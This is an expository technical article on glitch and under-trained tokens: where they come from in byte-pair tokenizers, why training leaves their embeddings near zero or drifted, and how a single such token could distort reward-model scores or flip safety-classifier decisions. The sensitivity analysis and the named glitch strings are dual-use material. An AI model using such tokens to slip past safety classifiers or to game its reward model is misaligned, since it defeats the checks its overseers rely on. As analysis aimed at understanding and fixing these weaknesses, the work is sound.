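# Glitch and Under-Trained Tokens as Single-Token Failures of Reward Models and Classifiers

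## How unused tokens get into reward models and classifiers

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave abnormally when it appears in the input. Most known glitch tokens almost never appeared in the model's training data. Researchers first described them in models that write text, but models that score text, such as reward models and safety classifiers, use the same vocabularies. A reward model gives a response a score for how much people would like it, and a safety classifier estimates the probability that a text is harmful. Developers usually make both by taking a pretrained language model (the backbone) and training it further to output a score. The new model keeps the backbone's vocabulary, including the entries that were rare or absent in the original training data.

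### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number on that list. A token may be a word, a word fragment, a punctuation mark, a single byte or a control symbol, and many tokens include the space before a word. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model whose tokenizer many later models reused, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Google's first Gemma models have about 256,000.

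The token's ID selects one row, called the embedding row, from a table of learned vectors, and the rest of the network receives only that row for the token. In the smallest GPT-2, the row contains 768 numbers. It contains information about the token's spelling only if training put it there, so readable letters don't help the network interpret a token whose row barely changed during training.

Most current tokenizers get their list from byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to splitting words. It starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the list has the desired length. On the four words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", with a dot marking the end of a word, the algorithm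 makes these merges:

- r + · → r·
- l + o → lo
- lo + w → low
- e + r· → er·

The tokenizer then splits "lower", a word that isn't in the sample, into "low" and "er·". Most newer tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters, so they can encode any text.

Even this toy example produces unused tokens. After the third merge, "lo" no longer appears on its own in any of the four words, and after the fourth, neither does "r·", yet both stay in the vocabulary. Sennrich and colleagues noticed the same thing in their translation data, where every "safeguar" had become part of "safeguard". They left infrequent units out of their network's vocabulary, but many later language models kept such units.

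### From a language model to a score

The last layer of a language model holds a second vector for each token, called the output row. The model compares its final hidden state with every output row to compute how likely each token is to come next. A reward model doesn't predict the next token, so it doesn't need this step. In the standard construction, described in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the backbone reads the prompt x and the response y, and a small linear head turns the hidden state at the last token into a single number, the reward r(x, y). A token in the middle of the response still affects the reward, because the attention layers pass information from it to later positions.

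The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people chose and one that they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the two rewards into the probability that a person prefers the chosen one:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability:

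L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A response whose reward is 1 higher than another's has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 raises that to 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. The loss therefore constrains the rewards of the training responses only relative to each other. It does not directly constrain the reward of a text containing a token that appears in none of those responses.

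Safety classifiers follow two main designs. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B to answer "safe" or "unsafe", each of which is a single token, and read the score off the probability of that first token. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) spells out the calculation for a classifier of this sort. If z stands for the raw output value of a token, then

p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

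and the system flags the text when p(unsafe) reaches a threshold that the operator sets. The formula equals σ(z_unsafe − z_safe), the same S-shaped function of a difference as in the Bradley-Terry model. A text that already lies just under the threshold needs only a small push.

The other design attaches a classification head to the backbone. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version with one head for the user's prompt and another that rates each token of the response as it appears. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, put a head of this kind on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model. Their classifier irreversibly declares a response unsafe if the probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row. They explain that isolated spikes trigger a single threshold, while a rule that waits for a long run of high scores misses short harmful answers.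 They therefore let one token decide, but only if its score is very high. One such spike may be enough to stop a harmless response, although the rule is not evidence that under-trained tokens cause these spikes.

Both designs keep the backbone's entire embedding table, and the dataset for the second round of training is small. Inan and colleagues had 13,997 labelled prompts and responses and used three quarters of them for fine-tuning, while Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries. One of those entries is " Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files". *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a survey of under-trained tokens in more than twenty open models, found that it was under-trained. A collection of conversations about violence, drugs and crime very probably does not contain this token, in which case fine-tuning gave the model no example of how to treat it. This is an inference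 from the size and subject of the data, not a count of its tokens.

### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

The first widely read report was *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, published in early 2023 by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who were working in SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They were clustering the embedding rows of GPT models as part of a method for finding prompts that lead to a given output. They expected the token nearest each cluster's centre to be typical of the cluster, but the same few strings kept coming up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and most of the time the string did not belong to that cluster. In GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's tokenizer, many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all rows. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that the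 tokens had the shortest vectors.

They then asked ChatGPT about the strings and found that it could not repeat them; for " SolidGoldMagikarp" it gave back "distribute". To look for more, they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, one at a time. They gave the few thousand tokens it failed to repeat to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 tokens. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly word fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

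*ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023) reproduces a tweet in which Watkins reported that several of the names were the handles of Reddit users who count towards infinity in the forum r/counting, one number per post. The token " davidjl" probably comes from the user davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts there according to the software developer Willison in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. Other strings, such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", looked to Rumbelow and Watkins like leftover text from the back ends of online shops, and some looked like log files from gaming platforms.

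*solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* attributes glitch tokens to OpenAI building the vocabulary from scraped web text and then training the models on a more carefully selected collection. A commenter on the forum copy of the post suggested that user handles were probably frequent enough in Reddit data to become tokens, and that a later filter then removed comments containing only a number. This account fits the counts in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, which lists zero occurrences of " TheNitromeFan", "GoldMagikarp" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text.

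The recreation may differ from the original, though, and one result suggests that GPT-2 itself did learn something about " SolidGoldMagikarp", the most famous of these strings. Land and Bartolo confirm a token as under-trained only if its probability stays below 1% on prompts that should make the model repeat it. " SolidGoldMagikarp" met that condition in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which both use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2. They attribute the longer lists of under-trained tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 to training text that differed more from the text used to build the tokenizer. A list of under-trained tokens made for one model therefore may not hold for another with the same vocabulary.

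A better comparison in the same survey is between Pythia 6.7B and OLMo 7B, which are about the same size and both use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer. The developers of GPT-NeoX built that tokenizer from the Pile, a text collection. Pythia was also trained on the Pile, while OLMo was trained on different text. Land and Bartolo tested the 993 most suspicious tokens in each model and confirmed 14 as under-trained in Pythia and 178 in OLMo. The models' training differs in other ways too, but the mismatch between OLMo's training text and the tokenizer's is the obvious candidate for the cause.

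### Where under-trained tokens come from

A mismatch is not the only route. Pythia's 14 tokens include "FFIRMED", a piece of "AFFIRMED", and fragments of this kind arise even when tokenizer and model share their text. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, give " includ", " delet" and " tremend" as examples from Alibaba's Qwen models. Each was frequent when the algorithm created it, and then lost nearly all its occurrences to longer tokens such as " include" and " including". To find them, Sun and colleagues compute the share of a token's appearances in which it survives as itself:

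R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

Here F₁ counts the token in the finished tokenization, and F₂ counts the longer tokens that later merges build from it. A low R alone would catch useful pieces such as "import" too, so the test also requires the token's neighbours on at least one side to be highly predictable. By this measure, about 10% of the vocabulary in some widely used tokenizers consists of leftovers. Far fewer are severely under-trained, because misspellings and odd punctuation still occasionally put many of them in the training text. The same accidents can put them in the input of a reward model or classifier without an attacker.

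The tokenizer produces tokens made from usernames and web junk only when the text contains the exact string, and sometimes only when the surrounding characters also match. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp", for example, begins with a space. Putting a space before "$PostalCodesNL", a token in the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, makes the tokenizer split the text differently.

Some tokens in byte-level vocabularies go untrained because they represent bytes that valid text cannot contain. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses only 243 of the 256 possible byte values. A tokenizer that includes all 256 therefore has 13 tokens, including those for 0xF5 to 0xFF, that never occur in training. Land and Bartolo use these as ready-made examples of untrained tokens.

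Developers also add reserved tokens on purpose, for instance so they can introduce control symbols later without changing the tokenizer. GPT-J has 143 dummy entries that serve only to round its vocabulary up to 50,400. Land and Bartolo found signs that some models had nevertheless seen reserved control symbols in training, such as the one for a masked word. They suspect that programming guides mention these symbols in plain text and that the tokenizer converted them into the reserved tokens. A tokenizer that does this with training text may also do it with a user's message.

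Some tokens are unreachable, which means that the tokenizer never produces them from text. To find them, one can convert each token to its string, tokenize the string again, and check whether the same token number comes back. In Cohere's Command R, more than 1,400 emoji tokens that the developers added by hand fail this test, and all of them look untrained. They can enter the model only if someone feeds it the token numbers directly. However, some unreachable tokens have been trained. OLMo has over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, and the model saw many of them in training. Land and Bartolo trace this discrepancy in part to a change in the tokenizer software.

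The last source of unused tokens is a single document. Byte-pair encoding counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents it occurs in, so one repetitive file can produce merges on its own. Land and Bartolo found such a file in the published data behind StarCoder2, an open family of programming models. The file illustrates the maximum length of a Java variable name by repeating "Lorem ipsum" without spaces and with the typo "ipum", and several long tokens come from it. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) traced one of these tokens, number 48263, back through its merges and found that many of its building blocks are also under-trained. In a tokenizer they trained, tokens from a single PHP project named FHIR appeared within the first 5,000 merges, so a low token number doesn't prove that a token is widely used.

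The main source of these tokens depends on the backbone. Chizhov and colleagues categorized the 2% of tokens most suspected of being under-trained in several programming models. In StarCoder2 3B, 44% of them were full or partial names of variables or functions. In Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, whose vocabulary is three times as large, 93% were words or characters in non-Latin scripts. A classifier on a Qwen backbone would presumably inherit a similar mix, so its users might encounter such tokens more often in ordinary foreign-language text than in code.

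### Under-trained tokens and glitch tokens

"Under-trained" describes a token's history: it occurred so rarely in training that the training text hardly changed its vectors. Land and Bartolo reserve "untrained" for tokens that show clear signs of never having occurred in training. "Glitch" describes how a model behaves when the token appears in its input. The two usually occur together, so many writers use the words interchangeably, but either can occur without the other.

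The token " petertodd" is on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of weird tokens and triggered some of their strangest outputs, yet it appears 29 times in OpenWebText, and a colleague of theirs concluded that GPT's training data included the website of the person with that name. AI21's Jamba model has a start-of-text control symbol that was clearly present in its training data. When Land and Bartolo prompted the model to repeat the symbol, its probability never rose above roughly one in a hundred million, likely because the symbol appears only in the input and the model never had to produce it. Conversely, a token may have a poor embedding row and cause no visible harm, because the words around it determine the output.

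A token's training history is an even weaker guide to its behaviour in a scoring model. A reward model does not repeat strings, so the usual repetition test for glitch tokens does not apply, and the only symptom is a wrong score. Training counts and weights can show which tokens are under-trained in the backbone. They do not show whether adding one of those tokens to otherwise ordinary text can corrupt a reward or safety score, or whether developers can find the tokens that do so before deployment.

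## What training does to a token it rarely sees

Training changes a language model in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text. The optimizer then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much a small change to each number in the model would raise the loss, and moves each number slightly in the opposite direction. A token missing from the batch is not in the input, but the model still assigns it a probability at every position, so its embedding row and its output row change quite differently.

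### Input rows

If a token is missing from the batch, the network never reads its embedding row. Changing the row then cannot change the loss, so its gradient is exactly zero. What happens to the row then depends on weight decay, a rule that keeps the numbers in a model from growing too large. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, multiplies every number under weight decay by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. After T steps without the token, the length of its row is

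‖e(T)‖ = ‖e(0)‖ × (1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

With λ = 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0004, each step removes 0.004% of the length:

| Steps without the token | Fraction of the starting length left |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.67 |
| 100,000 | 0.018 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Liu, Sun and colleagues checked this formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026). OLMoE's developers applied weight decay to all parameters, including the embeddings (*OLMoE*, 2024). At their learning rate, which peaked at 0.0004 and then fell, this decay should shrink an unseen row to a few trillionths of its starting length. Liu and colleagues found 251 near-zero rows, and 250 of them had lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹². None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every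 token that did occur had a row between 0.11 and 0.60 long. The nearly identical lengths are better evidence that the tokens never occurred in training, because even one occurrence would have given a row a gradient of its own. The sample can't prove this because it is less than 0.01% of the training text.

AdamW divides each gradient by a running average of that gradient's size, so even a row's first gradient produces a step of ordinary size. When Liu and colleagues continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, with a modified form of gradient clipping, the near-zero rows whose tokens appeared in the text grew from a length of at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a median of 0.010. A row's length can therefore distinguish quite sharply between tokens never seen in training and tokens seen rarely, but a longer row has not necessarily acquired a useful meaning.

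Depending on how a model's training applies weight decay, an unseen token's row either ends up close to zero or stays roughly at its random starting value. Land and Bartolo report that the software behind GPT-NeoX and Pythia applies weight decay only to weights used in the current step, so unseen rows keep a low but non-zero length. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, while version 1.7 decayed its embeddings and has near-zero rows. OLMo 2's developers turned off weight decay for embeddings again. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that decay made the embeddings very small, which can produce large gradients in the early layers, and that a comparable run with decay had more training spikes.

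### Output rows

The output row e_i of token i determines its raw output value, e_i · h, where h is the final hidden state. The model turns these values into probabilities p_i, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. The gradient for row e_i is then

- (p_i − 1)h if token i is the correct next token
- p_i h if it is not

A token that never occurs in the training text is never the correct next token, so plain gradient descent adds −ηp_i h to its output row at every position, where η is the learning rate, p_i is the probability the model gives the token, and h is the hidden state. The same hidden states update the rows of all unseen tokens. The parts of these hidden states that vary between positions largely average out, while the part they share accumulates, so the rows drift in a shared direction. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and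 Stollenwerk, 2025) credits this result to Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021).

In a vocabulary of three tokens, suppose the correct token A has probability 0.70, B has 0.29, and C, which never occurs, has 0.01. Plain gradient descent moves their rows by +0.30ηh, −0.29ηh and −0.01ηh. These movements add up to zero, and C's row moves very little. Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, divides C's small gradients by their own typical size, so C's row moves about as far as the others. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that this rescaling also shifts the average of all rows away from zero. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the average row was 82% as long as a typical row under Adam, but only 3% as long when they used one common divisor for all tokens. Earlier work had attributed the shift of the whole vocabulary to the pushes alone. For an unseen token, the pushes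 explain the direction in which its row moves, and the optimizer affects how far it moves.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, prove that unseen output rows also move closer to one another. For two tokens i and j that never occur, one step of gradient descent with weight decay gives

‖e_i − e_j‖ after ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × ‖e_i − e_j‖ before

where r is the maximum length of the hidden state and p is the highest probability that the model gives to either token. The distance shrinks whenever r²p is less than λ. In a model whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers and a length of about 45, r² is roughly 2,000, so with λ = 0.1 the condition holds for any p below 0.00005. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens gives each of them 0.00002, which is already low enough. In effect, the random differences between the rows decay while the shared push remains.

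The proof does not cover AdamW, so Lazić and colleagues trained small models with it on logic problems, leaving 100 tokens out of the training data. The rows of these tokens became far more similar to one another than the rows of the other tokens did. This effect appeared even without weight decay, and normalizing the final hidden state made it stronger.

Most of the damage to rare tokens comes from ordinary text, according to an experiment by Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*. They trained a six-layer model and blocked parts of the gradient for the rarest 20% of the vocabulary. Blocking the gradient from positions where the correct token was another rare one barely helped. When they blocked it from positions where the correct token was more common, the model's perplexity on rare tokens, a measure of prediction error, was almost ten times lower.

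The pushes that output rows receive in training keep unwanted tokens improbable. *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* describes adding names from *The Lord of the Rings* to the vocabulary of a trained model. The output rows for the new names were untrained and had never received these pushes, and the model continued a sentence about dogs with only "Aragorn" and "Frodo". Land and Bartolo suggest that the shared direction acts as a learned constant that lets a model reliably rule out tokens that are never correct.

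### Tied matrices

Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, are "tied", meaning that they use a single matrix for both the embedding rows and the output rows. An unseen token in a tied model gets no gradient from the input side, but gradients from the output side still change the row that the network would read if the token appeared in a text. The row keeps an ordinary length and ends up pointing in the same direction as the rows of other unseen tokens.

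Liu and colleagues searched 291 open model repositories for tokens with near-zero embedding rows (length below 10⁻⁶), counting only tokens that the tokenizer can produce from text. They found such tokens in none of the 101 models with tied embeddings and in 67 of the 190 untied models (35%). In a sample of 979 such tokens, 92% had an output row at least 0.3 times the median length. This fits the derivation, in which only the embedding row receives no gradients.

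In tied models, similar rows cause problems at the input. Lazić and colleagues found that their logic models had difficulty distinguishing several unseen variable names. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 unused tokens that developers can repurpose, but the rows of these tokens were so alike that they made a poor starting point for fine-tuning.

Such a shared component may not show up in the language model's own loss. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, point out that subtracting the average output row from every output row shifts all raw output values equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a tied model, the same subtraction would change the network's input, because the input and output embeddings share the same rows.

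A reward model does not use the output rows, so their drift matters only if the backbone was tied, in which case it remains in the embedding table. Different unseen tokens should then affect the reward in similar ways, though this is inferred from the similarity of their rows, not measured. A classifier that answers "safe" or "unsafe" keeps the output layer but compares only the rows of those two tokens, both of which occur in its training data.

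### The first normalization layer

Most recent language models rescale a vector before each attention layer. A common method is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its components:

RMSNorm(h) = w × h / √(‖h‖²/d + ε)

Here d is the number of components, w is a set of learned weights, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) argues that such methods succeed because they are insensitive to the vector's scale. They lose this insensitivity when ε becomes the larger term under the square root.

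If d = 4,096, ε = 10⁻⁶ and all the weights are 1, normalization scales a row of length 1 to a length of 64. An unseen row of length 0.2 has ‖h‖²/d ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁶, about ten times ε, and is scaled to a length of 61. The first attention layer therefore receives a vector with no learned meaning at almost the same size as a common word's vector.

For an unseen row of length 3.4 × 10⁻¹², as in OLMoE, the term ‖h‖²/d is negligible, so the layer divides the row by √ε = 0.001. This makes the row a thousand times longer, but at 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ it is still practically zero. The boundary between the two cases is a length of √(εd), here 0.064.

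A token whose embedding row is near zero does not stay near zero in a Transformer. The attention layer computes a query from the current token's vector and compares it with the earlier tokens. If the query is zero, every comparison gives the same result, so the layer adds a plain average of the information from the preceding text (assuming no bias terms). Liu and colleagues also find that one attention layer restores a normal scale. In Llama 3.1 8B, shrinking a row in the middle of a sentence from length 1 to 10⁻³⁰ left its gradient between 56 and 98. By this derivation, a near-zero token mostly takes on information from its context, while a random row of moderate length adds content that the text does not contain. The shortest rows therefore need not be the most harmful ones in a reward model.

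There are two exceptions. At the first position there is no earlier text to average, so the vector can stay near zero unless the input begins with a start-of-text marker. The second exception is models such as Mamba and xLSTM, which replace some or all attention layers with a running summary of the text. Many of them multiply what they read from this summary by a quantity computed from the current token. That quantity is close to zero for a near-zero row, so the vector stays small through several layers while its gradient grows by a large factor in each. Liu and colleagues measured gradients more than 30 orders of magnitude larger than normal in some of these models. Standard gradient-clipping code then overflows and sets the gradients of the whole batch to zero without reporting an error, which happened in about 20% of the steps when they trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu. Fine-tuning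 all the parameters of a scoring model on such a backbone could lose training data in the same way. The clipping problem does not arise when a finished model scores text, because scoring involves no gradients.

### Two gaps in a scoring model's training

When developers fine-tune a backbone to produce scores, only the embedding rows of tokens in the preference or safety data receive gradients. Weight decay barely changes the other rows in a short run. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, a row loses 0.1% of its length. LoRA trains small added matrices and usually freezes the embedding table, in which case no row changes.

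A token can lack training at either of two stages. Tokens in the pretraining gap hardly ever occurred in the backbone's training text. Tokens in the fine-tuning gap were common there but are missing from the fine-tuning data, as a Finnish verb would be from an English preference dataset. Most tokens in the pretraining gap will also be missing from the fine-tuning data, since a string that is rare in trillions of tokens seldom turns up in a few thousand comparisons.

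Liu and colleagues confirmed that fine-tuned models inherit near-zero rows from their backbones. They also searched for the tokens in 8,000 documents from each of several datasets, and found none in English web text, English instruction data, code or mathematics. They estimated that 11% to 19% of 128-example batches from Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset, would contain at least one. They did not test preference or safety datasets, but English ones would probably resemble the English instruction data.

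The gradient shows why the training loss does not constrain a missing token's effect on the score. Let u be a token that never occurs in the fine-tuning data, with embedding row e_u. The loss L is computed only from texts without u, so

∂L/∂e_u = 0 for every possible value of e_u

The training loss would be exactly the same if e_u were any other vector, but the reward of a text containing u depends on e_u. Fine-tuning also adjusts the layers that process e_u, but it adjusts them to fit other tokens, so the effect on u is a by-product.

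All this applies to both gaps, but the consequences probably differ. The row of the Finnish verb contains information from pretraining, and the backbone has learned to process it much like related words that occur in the fine-tuning data. The reward model may therefore generalize to it correctly. A token in the pretraining gap has no such related words. Its effect on the score may still be small, because normalization limits the size of its vector and the other words in the text also affect the score. The derivation shows only that training would not correct a large effect. The tests on actual reward models address whether large effects occur.

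Accuracy on held-out comparisons, which developers set aside for testing, does little to reveal such errors. Suppose a token occurs in one of every 100,000 responses and the test set has 2,000 pairs, or 4,000 responses. The token has about a 4% chance of appearing in the test set. If it appears once and reverses the model's choice, accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points, far less than the sampling error.

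An under-trained token's effect on the reward is even harder to detect when the token is in the prompt, because both responses in a pair share the same prompt. If the token adds 5 to both rewards, neither the loss nor the accuracy changes. The error matters only when someone compares rewards across prompts or with a fixed threshold. Safety classifiers don't have this problem because they score each text separately, but the error still shows up only if their test data contains the token.

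### Untrained control tokens at the scoring position

Control tokens are a special case because an untrained one may appear in every input. Chat models use these tokens to mark where a message begins and ends and who wrote it. A reward model computes its score at the last token, which is often the marker that ends the response. If the backbone is a base model, which has not been trained on chats, this marker may be untrained.

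In *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, Han (2024) lists the end-of-turn marker, the two markers around the speaker's role and the reserved tokens as untrained in Meta's Llama 3 base models. Han warns that fine-tuning a base model with the chat format can produce invalid gradients ("not a number"). Two modified versions of the model on Hugging Face describe the weights of the three markers differently. imone's *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding* gives them as zero, while *Meta-Llama-3-8B-InitializedEmbeds* describes them as randomly initialized. Zero or nearly zero is more plausible, since Liu and colleagues list Llama 3.1 8B among the models with near-zero rows. But their gradients for that model were stable, which suggests that a near-zero row in the middle of a text does not by itself make the gradients invalid. Neither Han nor imone gives measurements of the failure.

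The usual fix is to replace the untrained rows with the average of the trained ones. imone does this for the three markers' embedding and output rows, averaging over the first 128,000 tokens. Han stresses that the average must leave out the untrained rows, because including many zeros would make the average vector too short. An average output row gives the marker the average raw output value, and so a probability of at most about 1 in 128,000, which keeps the marker from dominating the output as "Aragorn" did. *Meta-Llama-3-8B-InitializedEmbeds* instead copies the rows from the chat version of the model. Han more simply advises using the chat format only with the chat version, or else training the embedding and output layers too.

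Resetting rows worked about as well as Liu and colleagues' own method in their Telugu experiment, but in another model, Falcon3-7B, it raised the average loss on rare tokens from 3.8 to 9.8. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more gradual approach for chat markers that had kept their random starting rows throughout pretraining. The smaller of two models learned to use the markers without trouble, but the larger one became unstable. Its developers then set each marker's row to the average of the rows for the pieces of its name and trained only the embedding and output layers for 100 steps before training the full model again. They found this gave the most stable training.

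An untrained end marker is a fairly minor problem for a reward model. The marker occurs in every training example, so full fine-tuning updates its embedding row at every step. If the embedding table is frozen, the row stays near zero, but the later layers can adapt to it, and the first attention layer still brings in information from the response. Any constant the marker adds to the reward cancels when two responses are compared.

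The greater risk is a mismatch between training and use. The linear head was trained only on hidden states at the marker, so it receives a kind of input it was not trained on if software omits or replaces the marker, or cuts it off with the end of a long response. Han reports a similar problem in models that write text, where accuracy fell when the training examples began with two start-of-text markers and the later prompts with one. That reward models have the same problem remains an inference. Developers should also reset a scoring-position marker before fine-tuning, because the head depends on its hidden state and resetting it afterwards could change the score of every text.

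## In what sense a one-token failure is sharp

A score is sharp where a small change to the text changes the score a lot. Whether a one-token failure is sharp depends on how we measure the size of the change to the text. Four measures are useful here, and they give different results for glitch tokens.

In an invented example, a reward model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a 100-token response a reward of 2. Adding, deleting or swapping a common token moves the reward by 0.5. Inserting the token u, which never occurred in training, or replacing any other token with it lowers the reward by 8, to −6. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model then predicts a 0.03% chance that people prefer the changed response to the original.

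### Change per edit

The edit distance d between two sequences, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. The Lipschitz constant of a reward r is the smallest number G for which

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ G × d(x, x′) for all texts x and x′

The largest change from a single edit determines G, because any series of edits is made up of single edits. In the example, G is 0.5 with only common tokens and 8 when u is included. One token can therefore determine G for the whole model, no matter how rare the token is or what its embedding row looks like.

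The sharpness of the failure depends on whether edits are counted in tokens or characters. The string " SolidGoldMagikarp" is one token but 18 characters, so a drop of 8 is only 0.44 per character. But typing a single space can change several tokens at once, as it does before "$PostalCodesNL".

### Change per unit of embedding distance

A network receives vectors, so we can also divide the change in score by the distance between the old and new vectors. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) uses the standard definition of a bound on this ratio: a function f has Lipschitz bound K if ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all inputs.

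Suppose that all common tokens have embedding rows of length 1, at right angles to one another. Any two of them are then √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The result for u depends on the length of its row (again taken to be at right angles to the others):

| New token | Distance from the old row | Change in reward | Change per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common token | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| u with a near-zero row | 1.00 | 8 | 8 |
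| u with a row of length 1 | 1.41 | 8 | 5.7 |
| u with a row of length 20 | 20.02 | 8 | 0.40 |

A near-zero row is no farther from the common rows than they are from each other, so the failure is steep by this measure too. With a very long row, the same drop occurs over a long distance, so the slope is hardly greater than for a common token. Unseen rows usually end up near zero or keep an ordinary length, so most failures caused by under-trained tokens should be steep by both measures.

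The slope is also meaningful between rows. Along the straight line from a common row to the near-zero row of u, the reward falls by 8 over a distance of 1, so its slope must be at least 8 in magnitude somewhere on that line. No token has its row at that point, and ordinary text never brings the network there.

Normalization layers can add to the steepness around short rows. In *Spike No More*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023) show that the derivative of layer normalization is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its input. They were investigating the cause of sudden jumps in training loss, and they recommend embeddings with a standard deviation close to 1. In the earlier RMSNorm example, the layer magnifies a small change to a near-zero row about 1,000 times, compared with at most 64 times for a row of length 1. These figures describe what would happen if the row changed,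 but in a finished model the row is fixed, and its score may be reasonable.

### Average sensitivity

Unlike the two worst-case measures above, average sensitivity describes the effect of a typical small change. For a function of n bits with two possible outputs, the sensitivity at one input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped, and the average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. PARITY, which tests whether the number of ones is even, has the highest possible value, n, because every flip changes the answer. FIRST, which returns the first bit, has a value of 1.

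For outputs that can take any value, *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) adds up squared changes instead of counting flips. We can do the same for tokens by replacing one token of an ordinary text with a random one and averaging the squared change in score. If every vocabulary entry is equally likely, u adds 8²/50,000 = 0.00128 to an average of about 0.25, or half a percent. If the replacements follow the frequencies of real text, and u makes up one token in a billion, it adds 0.000000064.

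To measure how hard a task is, *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) defines sensitivity relative to a distribution over input sequences. Weighting by real text is reasonable for that purpose, but a token that almost never occurs in the distribution has almost no effect on the result, even if the model fails on every text that contains it.

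The highest sensitivity at any single input leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a system accepts responses with a reward above 0, and call a position sensitive if replacing its token can reverse the decision. All 100 positions in the example response are sensitive when u is in the vocabulary, but none are without it, because any single replacement then leaves the reward at 1.5 or more.

The OR function, which returns 1 if at least one bit is 1, behaves the same way. Let a string of 20 zeros stand for ordinary text and a 1 for the glitch token. Flipping any one of the 20 bits changes the output, so the sensitivity at this input is 20, while the average sensitivity over all 20-bit strings is about 0.00004.

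Practical tests that replace tokens involve a similar choice. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) measures a token's importance by swapping it for its nearest neighbours and comparing the outputs. Whether such a test would ever try u depends on how "nearest" is defined. A near-zero row is fairly close to every other row in straight-line distance, but may be at any angle to it.

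### Interaction degree

Degree measures how many positions one has to consider together. The Efron-Stein decomposition, which *Satisfiability of Ordering CSPs Above Average* (2015) describes as a generalization of the Fourier expansion of functions of bits, splits a function of independently drawn tokens into a constant and one component for each set of positions:

r(x) = r₀ + Σ rᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ rᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

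Each component averages to zero over any one of its positions. The degree is the size of the largest set whose component is not identically zero. For functions of n bits, degree corresponds to frequency, and PARITY, with degree n, is the highest-frequency function.

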